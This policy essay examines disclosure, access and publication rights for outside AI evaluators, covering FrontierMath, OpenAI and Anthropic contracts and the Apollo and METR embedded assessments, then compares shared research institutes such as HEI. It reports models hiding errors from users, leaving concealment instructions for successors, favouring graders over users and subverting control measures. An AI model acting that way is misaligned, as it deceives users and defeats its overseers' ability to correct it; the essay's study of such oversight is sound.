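Governments are advising evaluators on what to disclose. ISED recommends that evaluators state why they developed an evaluation, which risks it tests for and in what contexts its results apply. A statement of purpose would have mattered for FrontierMath. One person in the LessWrong discussion said that some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning sign for dangerous capabilities, and might have objected to giving a developer a target to aim at.

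Developers vary in how much they disclose. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked companies whether independent organisations had tested a model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

| | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Yes, but would not name the testers | No | Yes, and named them |
| Longest continuous access | More than three weeks | – | More than two weeks |
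| Limits on the number of queries | None | – | Higher than for ordinary users, but capped |
| Publication | Ticked four different arrangements, from full freedom to company review | – | Prior approval for findings from the pre-release period |

Zhipu AI answered "yes" to a question about tests that had already taken place, but explained that it intended to share its model with outside organisations. A reader who saw only the ticked box would have credited it with tests that it may not have commissioned. OpenAI gave much fuller answers. It said it had paid some private consultants and had the final say over what its system cards included from an evaluator's report. The companies supplied all these answers themselves, and the survey doesn't show whether the evaluators would have agreed.

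Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company on a long list of items, giving a point for each adequate disclosure. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 items, which mostly concern training data and computing power. It received that point for naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not say whether any financially independent outsider had direct access to its training data. An outsider with that access could have searched the data for the FrontierMath problems, which would have been a better check than a verbal promise.

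These scores measure openness, not good conduct. One item covers the pay and working conditions of the people who prepare training data, and a developer can earn the point by admitting that it doesn't know them.

### A one-page form

Epoch AI could have revealed the FrontierMath problem by publishing a short disclosure form with the benchmark and updating it for the o3 launch. The answers below are what Epoch AI could truthfully have written on 20 December 2024.

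| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who paid, and for what? | OpenAI, for 300 problems |
| Who owns the test? | OpenAI |
| Who can see the questions and the answers? | Epoch AI and OpenAI. We are preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI will not see |
| What may they use them for, and is that in writing? | Not for training, by verbal agreement only |
| What does the contract stop the evaluator from saying or sharing? | We needed permission to name OpenAI, and need written permission to share the problems |
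| What have you left out of earlier reports? | OpenAI's role, from four versions of the paper |
| Who ran the test behind the headline score, and has anyone repeated it? | OpenAI. Nobody has repeated it yet |
| Where are the test plan and the other results? | Not public |
| What do the contributors know? | Some know that an AI company is paying, but not which one |

Readers would have learned far more from the third and fourth answers than from the first. They could then have treated the 25.2% as a self-reported score from a developer that already had the test's answers, and waited for Epoch AI to check the score.

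In November, however, the contract would have prevented Epoch AI from filling in the first line. The form therefore needs to allow a third answer, "a contract forbids me to say", and evaluators need to agree to the form before they sign anything. One person in the LessWrong discussion similarly proposed that Epoch AI answer questions about hidden funders with "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A mathematician who saw "can't reply" next to the question about funding would at least have known to ask more before handing over a problem.

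## Access to evidence and the right to publish at AI companies

In November 2024, Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming its funder. An evaluator's contract with a developer usually also determines what the evaluator can see. Access and publication need to be considered together because the public learns of a danger only if an evaluator both finds it and is free to report it.

Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of finding a serious problem, but only a 10% chance of getting the developer's permission to publish it. Readers then have a 9% chance of hearing about the problem (0.9 × 0.1). They have the same 9% chance if the evaluator has a 90% chance of getting permission but sees so little evidence that it finds the problem only 10% of the time. In the first case, raising the chance of finding the problem to 100% would increase readers' chance of hearing about it to only 10%, while raising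 the chance of permission to 50% would increase it to 45%.

Safety testing has some value even when the results are kept secret, because the developer can still repair the faults it learns about. But outsiders can't check repairs they never hear about, and the developer has less reason to hurry when the faults aren't public.

### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. One agreement allowed an evaluator to use its results for non-commercial research and publication. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI had to approve the text in writing before anyone else saw it.

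The agreement defined confidential information very broadly, to include unreleased models, everything those models produced, and any work the evaluator did with them. If an evaluator found that an unreleased model gave dangerous answers in 12 of 100 attempts, it could not publish its own figure without OpenAI's permission. "Unreleased" applied to each version separately, so results from a version without safeguards would usually stay confidential even after the ordinary version went on sale. The agreement's terms were also confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

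Another, less strict excerpt ended most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and let researchers publish non-commercial results from the publicly released version. But two years is a long time in this field. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than eleven months.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security testing firm Irregular that were published after such a review. Both purposes are reasonable, since an evaluator can misread a log or accidentally explain how to get around a safeguard. But the approval clause, as OpenAI published it, doesn't limit the company to those two grounds, so an evaluator has to rely on OpenAI's restraint, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

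Evaluators once had even less access. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, companies had given METR some non-public access and computing credits for informal tests, but METR had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. The post also quotes the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, as saying that it would need to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own further training of the model before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

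### The pledges of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of two developers promised much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would work inside his company with employee-level access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with the same promise on 12 September.

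Later that month, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Besides the Hugging Face attack, which no test of the finished model could have caught, the paper points to other dangers that arise before release. A badly behaved model might run copies of itself inside the company or corrupt its successor's training long before anyone outside could use it.

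Apollo Research argues that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model cannot tell whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where staff use it, or what happens after an alarm. Apollo's *All Governances Papers* also argues that evaluators need deeper access because models can recognise tests. This includes white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings.

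Neither pledge settled the details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published on 21 September, lists seven design questions, including scope, timing, disclosure and what an evaluator should do about an urgent danger. It recommends that developers immediately begin assessments of three subjects: how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

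Publication was the hardest part to agree on. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA, cites a person who said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Another person said the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a risk. A plausible example is the rule a developer uses to reward a model during training. A competitor could copy it, but it may also show whether the model earned rewards for hiding its mistakes.

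Developers also have some reason to be cautious about security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an evaluator that works with several rival developers would be an attractive target if it kept their secrets on its own computers.

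### Anthropic's terms for METR and SecureBio

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

Each exclusion has an ordinary justification. Customers haven't agreed to let METR read their conversations, although without those conversations METR cannot directly check how the models behave in everyday use. The architecture would be very valuable to a competitor, and METR can probably judge most risks from the models' behaviour and the company's records. The exclusion of privileged information seems the easiest to abuse. If lawyers direct the investigation of an incident, much of what they write may be privileged, so METR might learn that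 something had happened but not what the company concluded. There is no evidence that Anthropic uses its lawyers this way.

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question those in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. For instance, METR could write that Anthropic had removed a figure that the main conclusion depends on, and that METR disagreed with the reason. Readers could then give the conclusion less weight, even without seeing the figure.

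METR had some experience assessing redactions. In its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. In both reviews, METR commented on cuts to Anthropic's reports, whereas the October terms let it object to cuts to its own.

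A right to object doesn't restore the missing text, however, and a developer can remove a great deal without a veto, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up its research. METR's conclusions still reached the public, which a veto could have prevented. An NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, says the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build better AI on its own.

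Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third and broadest tier, which METR has, combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those in the second.

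The evaluators with the least access also have the weakest right to publish, which is odd because they have the fewest secrets to leak. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wants to know an evaluator before giving up control over what it publishes. SecureBio, the best-known evaluator in the first tier, also handles biological details that could be dangerous if published. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

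Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. A trial period is a normal precaution with a new partner, but it also makes SecureBio's future access depend on the company whose report it is reviewing. A firm promise would be better for SecureBio's independence. For example, Anthropic could state in advance that any evaluator that completes one review without a security breach moves up a tier, whatever it concludes.

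The other evaluator partnerships are also at an early stage. They include one with Accenture's Faculty, and Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face. Experts told Reuters they worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

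- **Apollo Research** examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** looks for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a separate METR assessment of the monitors.
- **Transluce** checks what is missing from the alignment tests OpenAI runs in the later stages of training.
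- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models during training, to help find and fix faults.

All four have some access to internal resources. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. The selection depends on what each assessment needs. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has chosen, and may sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alarms from the monitors. METR therefore has considerable freedom over its methods, but the choice of run limits what it can conclude about OpenAI's other models.

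Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns, so its role differs from an auditor's. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing an offer that large suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI might make another offer, and a possible buyer has influence over a company even if nobody mentions a sale.

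OpenAI supplies tools and computing power for Apollo's work, as well as its usual offer of payment. Its announcement includes rules on cooling-off periods, the timing of publication, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, so the company had at least considered several problems that auditors in other industries have faced.

### Apollo Research inside OpenAI

The fullest account of any of the four agreements comes from the evaluator, Apollo Research. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months within OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control.

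According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI had found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, a model can increasingly favour what its grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants.

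Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims, and will list in each the questions it couldn't answer. Apollo's team can see relevant code and data, and records from reinforcement learning that show the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. The team can also question saved versions of a model from partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data just because they might be unfavourable.

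Similar rules apply to publication. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge. These terms offer more than the 2025 contract terms did, but they depend on good faith. A damaging record from a training run is nearly always confidential, so OpenAI could usually give an acceptable reason for removing it.

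Apollo also has a conflict of interest. It previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it now has to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Accountants would call this a self-review threat. The threat is mild, since Apollo's part was to look for weaknesses in the methods, and the experience probably makes its team better at the job.

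### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations must be on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), and the team works on OpenAI's computers. If an employee outside the approved group approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

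Apollo also may not publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system stopped recording for two days during a training run. If Apollo had access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and report it if found, subject to redaction. Without access, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to its conclusion, but not what the engineer had described.

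OpenAI has a fair argument for such a rule. Employees can be wrong about systems they don't work on, and readers can hold the company responsible if its formal statement is false. Apollo is also better off under a rule that lets it report a refusal than under a ban on using staff interviews at all.

The burden falls mainly on the employee. Apollo has to reveal what it heard in order to request an attestation, and if only a few approved people knew about the monitoring gap, OpenAI could probably guess who mentioned it. An engineer who realises this might say nothing. Private interviews avoid the problem. In a proposal on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow them, along with timely publication and openness about limits on access and redactions.

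METR's interviews in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report were meant to check the company's written answers. A developer could defeat the purpose of such interviews by choosing the interviewees and sitting in on their first conversations with assessors. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, which helps if OpenAI usually agrees.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

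In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, which also gave employees a reason to be nervous. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reports that the three later said they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators.

The NPR report gives no reason for the dismissals of the three, and their later statements do not show that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, provides a telephone line for anonymous reports, and confirms employees' right to go to government agencies.

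That policy is less helpful to an employee who wants to talk to Apollo, which is not a government agency. An employee with doubts about a training run could complain to a manager or write to California's attorney general, but would need OpenAI's authorisation to discuss confidential details with embedded evaluators. Extending the ban on retaliation to cover conversations with them would be an easy improvement. It would matter even if the October dismissals were unrelated to evaluation, because other employees can't be certain of that.

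### Is this employee-like access?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several people who work on AI safety said the November agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the non-profit research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

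The omission of Slack matters because an evaluator can only request a document if it knows or suspects that the document exists. Employees learn about problems by accident, by overhearing a complaint or reading a thread about a failed test. Von Arx made the related point that interviews help evaluators discover what they have overlooked. An evaluator limited to an agreed list of records can check the developer's claims quite thoroughly and still miss a worrying problem.

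Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He said Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to back away from the promise quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he also thought the agreements did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's 12 September statement.

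OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI might also reasonably object that few of its own employees can see everything. Staff messages contain personal details and commercial plans unrelated to safety.

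OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution. California sued the company the same week as the announcement. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An embedded evaluator's notes might become evidence in a case like that. But none of this justifies the original promise, because OpenAI's need for confidentiality was just as obvious in September.

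### The dispute of December 2026

The disagreement soon became public. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

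Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. According to Infobae, Chen confirmed that he meant the reinforcement learning run that used the most computing power. It also reported that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

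Both descriptions could be accurate, since the largest reinforcement learning run is also one part of one model's training. That part may be enough to disprove the first of the four claims, which is false if Apollo finds a single case in which training rewarded subversion. To support the claim, Apollo would have to rule out such rewards throughout training, including in the stages it hasn't seen.

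The size of this problem depends on where a fault is likely to be. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some part of a model's training rewards subversion, and that Apollo would certainly notice this in any part it examined. If the fault, if it exists, has a 10% chance of being in the part Apollo can see, a clean result should lower your estimate only to 47%. If that chance is 60%, your estimate should fall to 29%, and if it is 90%, to 9%.

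Chen could argue that a fault is most likely in the largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo's earlier research partly supports this. Nightingale's researchers were more pessimistic and thought Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' aims.

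OpenAI has a selfish reason to give Apollo wider access, because narrow access limits Apollo's ability to reassure people more than its ability to alarm them. If OpenAI is confident in its training, it gains little by restricting the evidence. The best excuse for the restriction is probably practical, since six people cannot examine every stage in four months.

The dispute also shows the value of Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work. Under the 2025 terms, an evaluator that complained about its access might have broken the contract, because the terms were confidential. Apollo could complain while there was still time to change the arrangement, but it could not make OpenAI change it. Chen's reply also suggests that public criticism could damage the relationship that the rest of the pilot depends on.

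### The agreements compared

| | OpenAI's 2025 terms | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models about to go public; deeper access when OpenAI considers it necessary | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Selected models, code, training records and monitors, for agreed claims |
| Company veto | Yes, through written approval | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None over conclusions, but OpenAI can decline to confirm what staff say |
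| Redaction | Anything confidential, including the evaluator's results | Narrowly defined, and METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Staff interviews | Written answers to questions, in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR interviewed staff for its November assessment | Authorised staff only, with formal conversations on record |
| Payment | OpenAI offers fees; some evaluators decline | None | OpenAI supplies computing power and generally offers fees |

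Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the employee-equivalent access that Apollo called for in September. METR's staff can look around the internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, so they have some chance of finding problems they didn't know to ask about. They can't see customer data, however, so they still have less access than Apollo called for. An evaluator also can't fully examine a model's internal workings without knowing its architecture.

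Apollo's own agreement covers the right subjects. Its four claims extend from training to internal use and detection, most of which a test of a finished model would miss. But Apollo also argued that risks depend on a company's procedures and controls, and Apollo's team can learn about those only from records OpenAI has selected and staff OpenAI has authorised. METR's planned assessment of the monitors would partly make up for this limited access.

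Both agreements meet METR's request for openness about redactions and limits on access, but Apollo's does not meet METR's request for private interviews. Apollo's two reports in four months would match the quarterly pace that GovAI recommends if they appear on time, but no date for the final report was public in early December. Because a pilot isn't continuous, a developer could also change its training methods the week after the evaluators leave, and nobody outside the company would see the new records unless it invited the evaluators back.

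None of these agreements takes that last decision away from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up some control over what evaluators can say, but they still decide which evaluators get access and how much they can examine. They could give up some of that remaining control by contract, for example by agreeing to host METR for three years with no right to end the arrangement over an unfavourable finding.

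### Google, Meta and xAI

Less is publicly known about outside access at the other large American developers. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report and let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning, but only for a limited period. xAI has also given METR some access, although in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey it reported no outside tests before release.

Employees of these companies may also know less about how to raise a concern safely. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, wrote in an undated update that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. It described OpenAI's as the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier AI company at that point, and disclosed that it had discussed the policy with OpenAI's leadership. An embedded evaluator at a company without a published policy would struggle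 to tell staff what protection they had before asking them to talk.

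## Institutes shared by industry, government and scientists

Each of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2026 is between one developer and one evaluator, and the developer decides which evaluator gets access. An institute that several parties share could make that choice instead. People usually call such a body multi-stakeholder, but the term is vague, because the parties might share any of four things: the money, the seats on the board, the agenda (which questions the body studies) or the decisions (who does each study and what the body publishes). A trade association that gives a charity one seat on its board shares very little. An institute can also take half its money from an industry without letting that industry decide anything.

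A car maker has reason to pay on those terms, because regulators tend to discount studies that it both pays for and controls. To get a finding that its opponents will accept, it has to give up control over the finding. Two companies in a commercial dispute often split an arbitrator's fee for the same reason, and neither gets a vote on the ruling.

The sponsors can still stop paying, but this is less of a threat to the institute's independence if they want opposite things. A finding that annoys one will probably please the other, so the institute can't protect its income by favoring one side. This safeguard disappears if the sponsors come to want the same thing.

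### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle makers test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on bad terms, and Greenbaum, a former president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), describes the research of the time as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the car makers' chief executives wanted a better approach, so in 1980 they launched HEI as an independent non-profit, with the EPA and the vehicle industry each to provide about half of its core funding.

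According to Greenbaum and to the federal record of the EPA's latest grant, which HigherGov has republished, an HEI study goes through five steps:

1. Every five years, HEI asks its sponsors and other interested parties what they need to know, and writes a research plan.
2. HEI's board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee. The head of the EPA and the core industry sponsors must agree on the board's members, but they have no say over who joins the committees.
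3. About once a year, HEI invites researchers to compete for money on a topic from the plan. Outside experts assess the applications, the research committee picks perhaps four to eight, and the board gives final approval after reviewing how the committee chose.
4. The research committee oversees the work. The researchers are free to publish in journals, but they also owe HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, and HEI can see all their data.
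5. The review committee examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes both, whatever the result.

The second committee is useful because a group that picked a study and supervised it for years tends to think well of it. Requiring researchers to report every analysis makes it harder for them to leave out those with unfavorable results.

The sponsors still help to shape the five-year plan, and either side can block a candidate for the board. Presumably this lets car makers keep out campaigners and the EPA keep out lobbyists, leaving members who are acceptable to both. The Health Effects Institute lists an epidemiologist, a former dean of public health, the retired head of a scientific society and an investment manager among its board members.

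HEI also takes no policy positions. Its board worried that if HEI argued for a rule, readers would see its later results as support for that argument. HEI can report that some level of pollution is harmful, but it leaves others to argue about the legal limit.

There is some evidence that the design works. Both sides accepted the reanalysis of the Six Cities study by the Health Effects Institute (HEI), though the car industry had reason to hope for a different result. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study that found national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes, a result that car makers had no commercial reason to want. The same study found little benefit from local measures against traffic jams. But HEI chose which studies to highlight, so we can't tell from these examples how often its findings go against a sponsor's interests.

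### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*, the institute's funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry is typically balanced. It was less balanced in the year to June 2025.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
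| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Total income, including other sources | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |
| Total spending | $15.2 million | $15.7 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $8.4 million | $5.9 million |

The EPA's share of the core programme's funding from its two main sponsors fell from 45% to 30%, assuming all the industry money went to that programme. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because oil companies also fund HEI's energy research and the accounts don't separate that money from industry's core funding. The drop may also be partly due to timing, because a new EPA grant started just after the year ended.

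That grant is worth $15 million from September 2025 to August 2030, or $3 million a year. If industry keeps paying what it does now, the EPA will provide a little over a third of what the two sponsors give together. HEI can probably manage on that, but it is less able to absorb another year like the one in which it spent $2.5 million more than it took in. At that rate, its remaining assets would last a little over two years.

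The two sponsors' interests may also be getting closer. The grant record lists HEI's work under the administration's goals, which include "Restore American Energy Dominance" and the protection of American car-making jobs. Agencies have to list grants under some goal, so this is weak evidence about the science. But HEI's design works best when the government is willing to displease the industry, and HEI's own rules can't guarantee that.

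HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton among the energy programme's funders, and says that HEI selects, oversees and reviews all research independently of them. Yet the 21 peer reviewers whom HEI thanks for work on the programme in 2025 include one from ExxonMobil's biomedical subsidiary, one from the American Petroleum Institute (another HEI supporter) and one from the EPA. HEI doesn't say what they reviewed. They may have commented on a literature review or a planning document, and three reviewers out of 21 could hardly have controlled the outcome. Still, HEI could remove the doubt by stating next to each name what that person had read.

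### Wireless Technology Research

The US mobile phone industry's research programme of the 1990s also had outside advisers and a peer review board, but it ended in lawsuits and public quarrels. The main official account is *Research and Regulatory Efforts on Mobile Phone Health Issues* (2001), by the GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

In 1993 a lawsuit by a Florida man, who claimed that a mobile phone had caused his wife's brain cancer, attracted national attention. The FDA offered to run a joint research programme with CTIA, the industry's trade association. CTIA declined, mainly because it feared that government involvement would slow things down. It set up its own scientific group instead and promised $25 million over five years. George Carlo, an epidemiologist, ran CTIA's programme. According to RCR Wireless, a trade publication, CTIA's president had picked him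 on the advice of a public relations specialist.

CTIA at first paid the group month by month, so it could have cut off the money at almost any time. GAO's *Status of Research on the Safety of Cellular Telephones* (1994) recommended that federal agencies help make the research independent, for example by taking part in choosing proposals. An EPA official then joined the committee that reviewed proposals, and the FDA said it would be pleased to help oversee the research if asked. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented, but in 2001 it reported that no federal agency had overseen the programme.

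In 1995 the group became Wireless Technology Research (WTR), a non-profit that CTIA financed but did not run. Carlo chaired its three-member board and managed its daily work, without reporting to CTIA or anyone else. Members of WTR's peer review board, which a Harvard research centre coordinated, told GAO that this left too little accountability. In July 1997 the review board complained to Carlo that WTR was not always open about its finances and did not always follow outside experts' advice on what to study. Carlo later told GAO that WTR should have been more transparent, but that many outside experts had contributed to its agenda.

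WTR spent about $28 million, $25 million of it on the health effects of phone emissions. RCR Wireless' *True Goals of WTR Questioned by Industry* describes late payments to scientists in 1996, before most of the laboratory work had begun. When Americans had 45 million wireless phones, RCR Wireless reported that WTR still had no results on biological effects. Carlo pointed to the equipment WTR had developed for exposing cells and rodents to phone signals, and expected it to be valuable for 20 years. Scientists and officials told GAO that some of WTR's research was useful, but they questioned its choice of projects and how little it had produced for the money.

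In May 1999, near the end of the funding, Carlo announced that two studies had raised concerns. One had found genetic damage in human blood cells exposed to phone signals, and the other, he said, had found a statistically significant risk of a rare tumour. But the second study's analysis was unfinished, it had not been fully peer-reviewed, and its lead researcher disagreed with Carlo's interpretation. The version published in a leading medical journal in 2000 found no association between phone use and an increased risk of brain tumours. Carlo said he had spoken early because the public might be in danger. That is a respectable reason, but a review board can do little for a programme's credibility if the chairman announces findings before the reviewers have finished.

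By then WTR had critics among both scientists and the industry. RCR Wireless' *New WTR Findings Raise Questions* reports that Henry Lai, a scientist whose work WTR had funded, accused Carlo of wanting changes to a report on rats that would make it less damaging to the industry. The industry had not wanted the research it paid for to lead to a cancer warning. RCR Wireless' *Controversy Follows WTR to the End* reports that WTR and CTIA refused to release WTR's audits, although CTIA said they had found no problems.

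Carlo's warning suggests that WTR was more than a way to reassure the public. It seems to have lost credibility mainly because outsiders could not check how it spent the money or chose the research, and nobody had the authority to make it explain those decisions.

CTIA tried again in June 2000, this time with the FDA, to follow up the two worrying studies. The FDA would decide what research was needed, rank the proposals and review the results, while CTIA would pay and make the final decision on which proposals to fund. Formally, this gave the sponsor more control than it had over WTR, but CTIA expected the FDA's involvement to make the work more credible. GAO pointed out that if the FDA kept its recommendations on proposals secret, nobody could tell whether CTIA was following them.

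### Why HEI lasted and WTR did not

| | HEI | WTR |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The EPA and vehicle makers | The phone industry |
| Choice of leaders | The EPA and industry agree on the board | The trade association picked the founding head |
| Accountability of the person in charge | A president, with a separate chair of the board | One man chaired the board and ran the programme |
| Publication | A full report of each study, with the reviewers' commentary | The chairman announced two findings before full peer review |
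| Accounts | Published, with the auditors' report available on request | Audits withheld |

All five differences plausibly mattered. The shared choice of leaders was probably the most important, because an opponent of the car industry could trust HEI's board without trusting the car industry. WTR's critics had no such reason to trust Carlo. WTR could easily have added better accounts and a separate chair, which might have prevented some of the quarrels.

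Two cases can't show which differences were decisive, however. Any one of the five, or any combination of them, would fit the facts equally well. The programmes also differed in ways the table leaves out. HEI studied a hazard that turned out to be large, whereas WTR was looking for one that may not exist, and a programme that keeps finding nothing is easy to accuse of hiding something. Personalities mattered too. People designing new institutes study HEI because it survived, but other institutes may have had the same rules and closed without anyone writing about them.

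GAO mentions a British programme on mobile phones, for which government and industry each paid half, and a European one for which industry paid 60%. Finding out which rules matter would require comparing many such programmes, including failed ones.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and it is hard to say whether it counts as a shared institute. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a trust that pays the board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta cannot take the money back. The company chose the first co-chairs and then chose the other early members with them. Trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a ruling.

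Meta has to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations. The company therefore shares some decisions with outsiders but provides all the funding itself. The board is a multi-stakeholder body if sharing any one of the four things is enough, though it seems more informative to call it an outside tribunal that one company pays for.

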